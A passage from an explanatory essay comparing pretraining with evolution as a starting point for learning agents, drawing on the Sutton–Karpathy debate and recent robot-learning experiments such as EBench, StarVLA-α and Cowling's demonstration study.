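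Sutton also argued that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, never from the examples labelled with the right action that supervised learning requires. Infants, he said, wave their hands and move their eyes with no example of the correct movement to copy, and "squirrels don't go to school". Patel brought up seal hunting in the Arctic, which nobody could work out alone and each generation has to copy from its elders. Sutton accepted the example but regarded culture as a small addition to basic trial and error.

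Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said it always has been in practice, because researchers become attached to it and lose to methods that scale better, as in the Bitter Lesson. Although he objects to human data as the starting point, he does not want every machine to start blank. A child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital agent could learn once and have its knowledge copied into the next agent "as a starting place". Sutton thinks this Lamarckian inheritance would matter much more than learning from people.

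### Karpathy's reply

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) answered with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. It would not be able to do this so soon if it began by moving its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner with random weights does. He thinks that much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and that the rest adjusts something powerful that evolution has already built. AlphaZero's success at Go does not persuade him that blank-slate learning would work in the real world, because Go is a simple, closed environment.

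Engineers need information to set a network's billions of weights. Karpathy writes that nobody is going to rerun evolution, but the internet holds a vast number of documents. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gets the network past acting at random, after which reinforcement learning can take over.

He agrees with Sutton that animals do not learn by supervised learning, and that people shape language models at every stage, from the training text to the choice of reinforcement learning environments. He calls the resulting systems ghosts rather than animals, and says his uncertainty about his main conclusions is in the double-digit percentages.

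The zebra, like Zador's colts, is good evidence that animals do not start blank. It does not show that text can supply what a zebra inherits, since a network trained on documents has never had to control a body. Sutton could also be right about how animals learn and wrong about how little they start with. (He has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.)

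### The same robot with two different starts

Robot experiments can at least show whether pretraining gives a learner a useful start. In *EBench*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept each network's design fixed and changed its starting weights. A simulated two-armed robot had to perform 26 tasks, from carrying objects between places to fitting parts together with less than a centimetre to spare. Each network learned all 26 from the same 6,600 demonstrations, totalling 91.4 hours. The researchers then tested it on 510 episodes with objects, backgrounds and wordings absent from the training data.

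| Network | Success from random weights | Success from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 24.8% | 34.4% |
| π0.5 | 15.9% | 41.0% |
| XVLA | 15.7% | 24.7% |

Pretraining helped all three networks, though even the best one failed more often than it succeeded. π0.5 came first with pretrained weights but was nine points behind π0 with random ones, so the ranking of the designs depended on their starting weights. The developers built these networks with pretraining in mind, which may put the versions that started with random weights at a disadvantage.

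Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), warns that comparisons must distinguish a network's initial weights from the robot data it is later trained on. In *EBench*, the pretrained versions of π0 and π0.5 had already learned from large robot datasets as well as images and text, so their gains come from both general knowledge of the world and practice at moving robots.

Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested the value of robot practice more directly. The team pretrained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it for one task at a time, and compared it with networks trained from scratch on that task alone. The people running the 1,800 real-world trials did not know which network was controlling the robot.

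On five new simulated tasks, the pretrained network needed less than 30 per cent of the demonstrations to match one trained from scratch. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15 per cent of the demonstrations than the network trained from scratch did with all of them. Pretraining also helped more when conditions changed. After fine-tuning, the pretrained network was clearly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks already in the pretraining data under normal conditions, and on 10 of the 16 under altered ones. This fits Hasson and colleagues' account of direct fit.

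### When the advantage disappears

More training on the task itself can make up for a lack of pretraining. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several networks to control a low-cost robot arm. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and leave two red balls alone. One network, ACT, learned the task from scratch, while π0.5 started from pretrained weights.

| Demonstrations | ACT, successes in 40 attempts | π0.5, successes in 40 attempts |
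|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

The pretrained network, π0.5, had a large advantage over ACT with 12 or 25 demonstrations and no measurable advantage with 100 or more. ACT's lead at the end could be due to chance. π0.5 succeeded 70 per cent of the time after 25 demonstrations, and ACT needed between 50 and 100 to reach that level, so pretraining saved between 25 and 75 demonstrations. At an average of 17 seconds each, that is 7 to 21 minutes of recorded movement. By the break-even calculation, a great many tasks would have to share the pretraining to justify it.

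The two networks differ in design as well as in their starting weights, and ACT is not completely blank, because its image-processing part starts from weights trained on photographs. Cowling also fixed the number of training steps for each network, so π0.5 might have continued to improve with longer training. The experiment still shows the risk of measuring the value of a starting point with only one amount of data, since pretraining would have looked essential in a test with 12 demonstrations and useless in one with 100.

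### When more pretraining does harm

In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining on the wrong data can make a robot perform worse. They started with a network that had already learned from images and text, and trained some versions on a large collection of robot movements before teaching them the target tasks. The experiments included RoboTwin, which simulates a two-armed robot, and RoboCasa, which simulates a humanoid.

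| Extra robot data before the target task | Recorded movements | Success on RoboTwin | Success on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Open X-Embodiment, from many kinds of robot | 232,600 | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| InternData-A1, partly from similar robots | 630,000 | 63.6% | 35.4% |
| Varied examples from RoboTwin itself | 25,000 | 79.7% | 33.3% |

With RoboTwin's smallest training set, the extra data helped when it came from RoboTwin or from similar robots. With the largest, all four versions scored between 83.6 and 88.8 per cent, so practice on the task removed most of the difference, as it did for Cowling's arm. On RoboCasa, all three collections lowered success.

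In a more striking reversal in *EBench*, Gao and colleagues list π0 at 88.8 per cent on RoboTwin "from scratch" and 58.4 per cent with pretraining. Both versions seem to have had a pretrained start, however, because Ye and colleagues report the same 88.8 per cent for a network of the same type that started from Qwen3-VL, a pretrained vision-language model. The result therefore gives little reason to think that starting from random weights would work better.

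Pretraining on images and text has its own weakness as preparation for movement. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot controllers. The pretrained models did far better than networks that started from random weights, but a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it controlled a robot. The smallest model, Kosmos-2, had the best score of the nine on one set of tasks and the worst on another. Training a model to point at places in an image made it about 20 per cent better at pointing but no better at controlling a robot.

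The researchers traced much of the problem to vision. When they kept the visual part of one 4-billion-weight model fixed during robot training, the model succeeded in 27.6 per cent of trials. If that part had first learned from real images paired with robot movements, success rose to 45.7 per cent. A network evidently needs somewhat different visual information to pick up a cup than to describe one. Yet Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* that changing the original model too much also made it a worse starting point, so engineers have to add information about movement without destroying what was already useful.

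### What each process selects for

These failures point to a basic difference between pretraining and evolution. Let θ be the starting weights and U(θ) the weights an agent has after learning from that start. Pretraining looks for weights that make

L(θ)

small, where L is the error in predicting records such as text, images or movements. Evolution with Darwinian inheritance favours weights that make

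F(U(θ))

large, where F is the agent's fitness. Pretraining produces a good start only to the extent that weights with a low L also lead to a high F after learning. Training on Open X-Embodiment presumably lowered the network's error on recorded robot movements, yet it roughly halved success on RoboCasa.

| | Evolution | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | Which ancestors reproduced | Records of what people wrote, photographed, filmed or demonstrated |
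| Capacity | About 0.75 gigabytes in the human genome | About 8 gigabytes in π0.5 |
| Do learned weights pass on directly? | No, under Darwinian inheritance | Yes, as an exact copy |
| Do goals come with the start? | Yes, in animals and in simulations that evolve them | Not as a reward the agent can learn from |

Human records contain much more detail than reproductive success does, and they can help even a machine with a different body. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on first-person human recordings improved average task completion by over 55 per cent for robots with dexterous hands, compared with training from scratch. But no such records exist for most of what an animal inherits, such as how hard to contract a muscle to stand up. Evolution doesn't need examples of the right movement, because it can select any movement that works.

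### Capacity and copying

Cowling's π0.5 has about 4.14 billion weights and stored each as a 16-bit number when it controlled the arm. Its capacity is therefore

4.14 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁰ bits,

about eleven times that of the human genome. The difference is far larger in proportion to what each has to specify. The genome has about 0.00006 bits for each connection in the brain, while π0.5 has 16 bits for each weight. Storage space is only an upper limit on useful information, but it means that pretraining can keep a great deal of particular detail, including accidental detail that Zador's genomic bottleneck would force out.

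Patel interviewed Karpathy in October 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel argued that the genome is too small to carry knowledge itself, so it must carry a way of finding it. Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms, but said he wanted to build useful things, not animals. Zador's deer mice show that a small genome can also carry a particular skill, so Patel's distinction is too strict.

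Pretraining can also supply more than a fixed skill. Karpathy points out that language models adapt to examples in their input without changing their weights, much as Lange and Sprekeler's recurrent networks learned within a lifetime. So a pretrained network may inherit something like a learning rule. But designers still choose the robot's body and the algorithm that changes the network's weights.

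Unlike an animal's brain, a pretrained network can be copied, so a thousand robots can start with everything it has learned. Sutton wants the same for agents that learn from experience. But an exact copy can still be a poor starting point, as it was for Fernando and colleagues' Lamarckian cheetahs on the direction task.

### Goals that pretraining leaves out

A robot trained on demonstrations can reproduce behaviour that served a person's goal without having any measure of whether it has achieved that goal. In each demonstration used to train Cowling's robot arms, for example, the operator paused before moving, typically for 2.8 seconds. SmolVLA, a pretrained network, never started moving in 94 of 200 attempts. Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch, stayed still in 106 of 110. It had apparently learned that staying still was the correct action in the starting position. After Cowling cut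 the pauses from its training data, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts.

The arm's failure to move came from imitation rather than pretraining, since Diffusion Policy had no pretrained policy and the pretrained π0.5 always moved. But pretraining on recorded data is mostly imitation too. The arm received no signal that penalized standing still, whereas a forager that inherited hunger would lose reward by doing so and could learn to move.

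Karpathy's answer is to add reinforcement learning after pretraining, which lets a designer supply the goal. Sutton's agents also need a reward. He told Patel that the reward is arbitrary, and gave the examples of winning for a chess player and getting nuts for a squirrel. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better. Evolution chose the squirrel's reward, but a designer would have to choose the rewards for Sutton's agents, as for Karpathy's.

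### A test for evolution after pretraining

None of these robot experiments included an evolving population. Feng and colleagues' learngenes came from layers that had already learned, but their ants did not begin with a network pretrained on human records. To find out whether evolution still adds something, an experimenter could give two groups of agents the same pretrained network. One group would evolve for many generations, and the other would spend the same amount of experience and computation on ordinary learning. Evolution adds something if

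P(pretraining + evolution) > P(pretraining + more learning),

where P is performance in new environments after equal time to learn there. Both groups share the original pretraining, so its cost cancels out. A third group, with parents chosen at random, would supply the null model that evolutionary conditioning lacked.

Evolution could begin with the settings that control learning, which engineers now choose by hand, instead of changing all four billion weights. Cowling first trained only a small set of added weights in π0.5, and the arm succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. Training a much larger part of the network raised this to 130 of 200. In a small trial of the first method, multiplying the learning rate by ten raised successes from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10. An evolving population could search for such settings, as Fernando and colleagues' cheetahs did for their learning rates, but it would need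 to beat a random search with the same number of trials.

Goals are a more interesting target, because pretraining does not supply a reward. An experiment could put pretrained foragers in a world where they have to eat and reproduce. One group would learn from a fixed reward written by a designer, and the other from an inherited reward that mutation and selection could change. The experimenter would then poison a food that the designer's reward favours. If the group with the fixed reward kept eating the poison, while the other group recovered without anyone rewriting its reward, selection would have supplied something that the human records had not. But if a designer could correct the reward after a few deaths, an engineer would have little reason to wait for evolution to do it.
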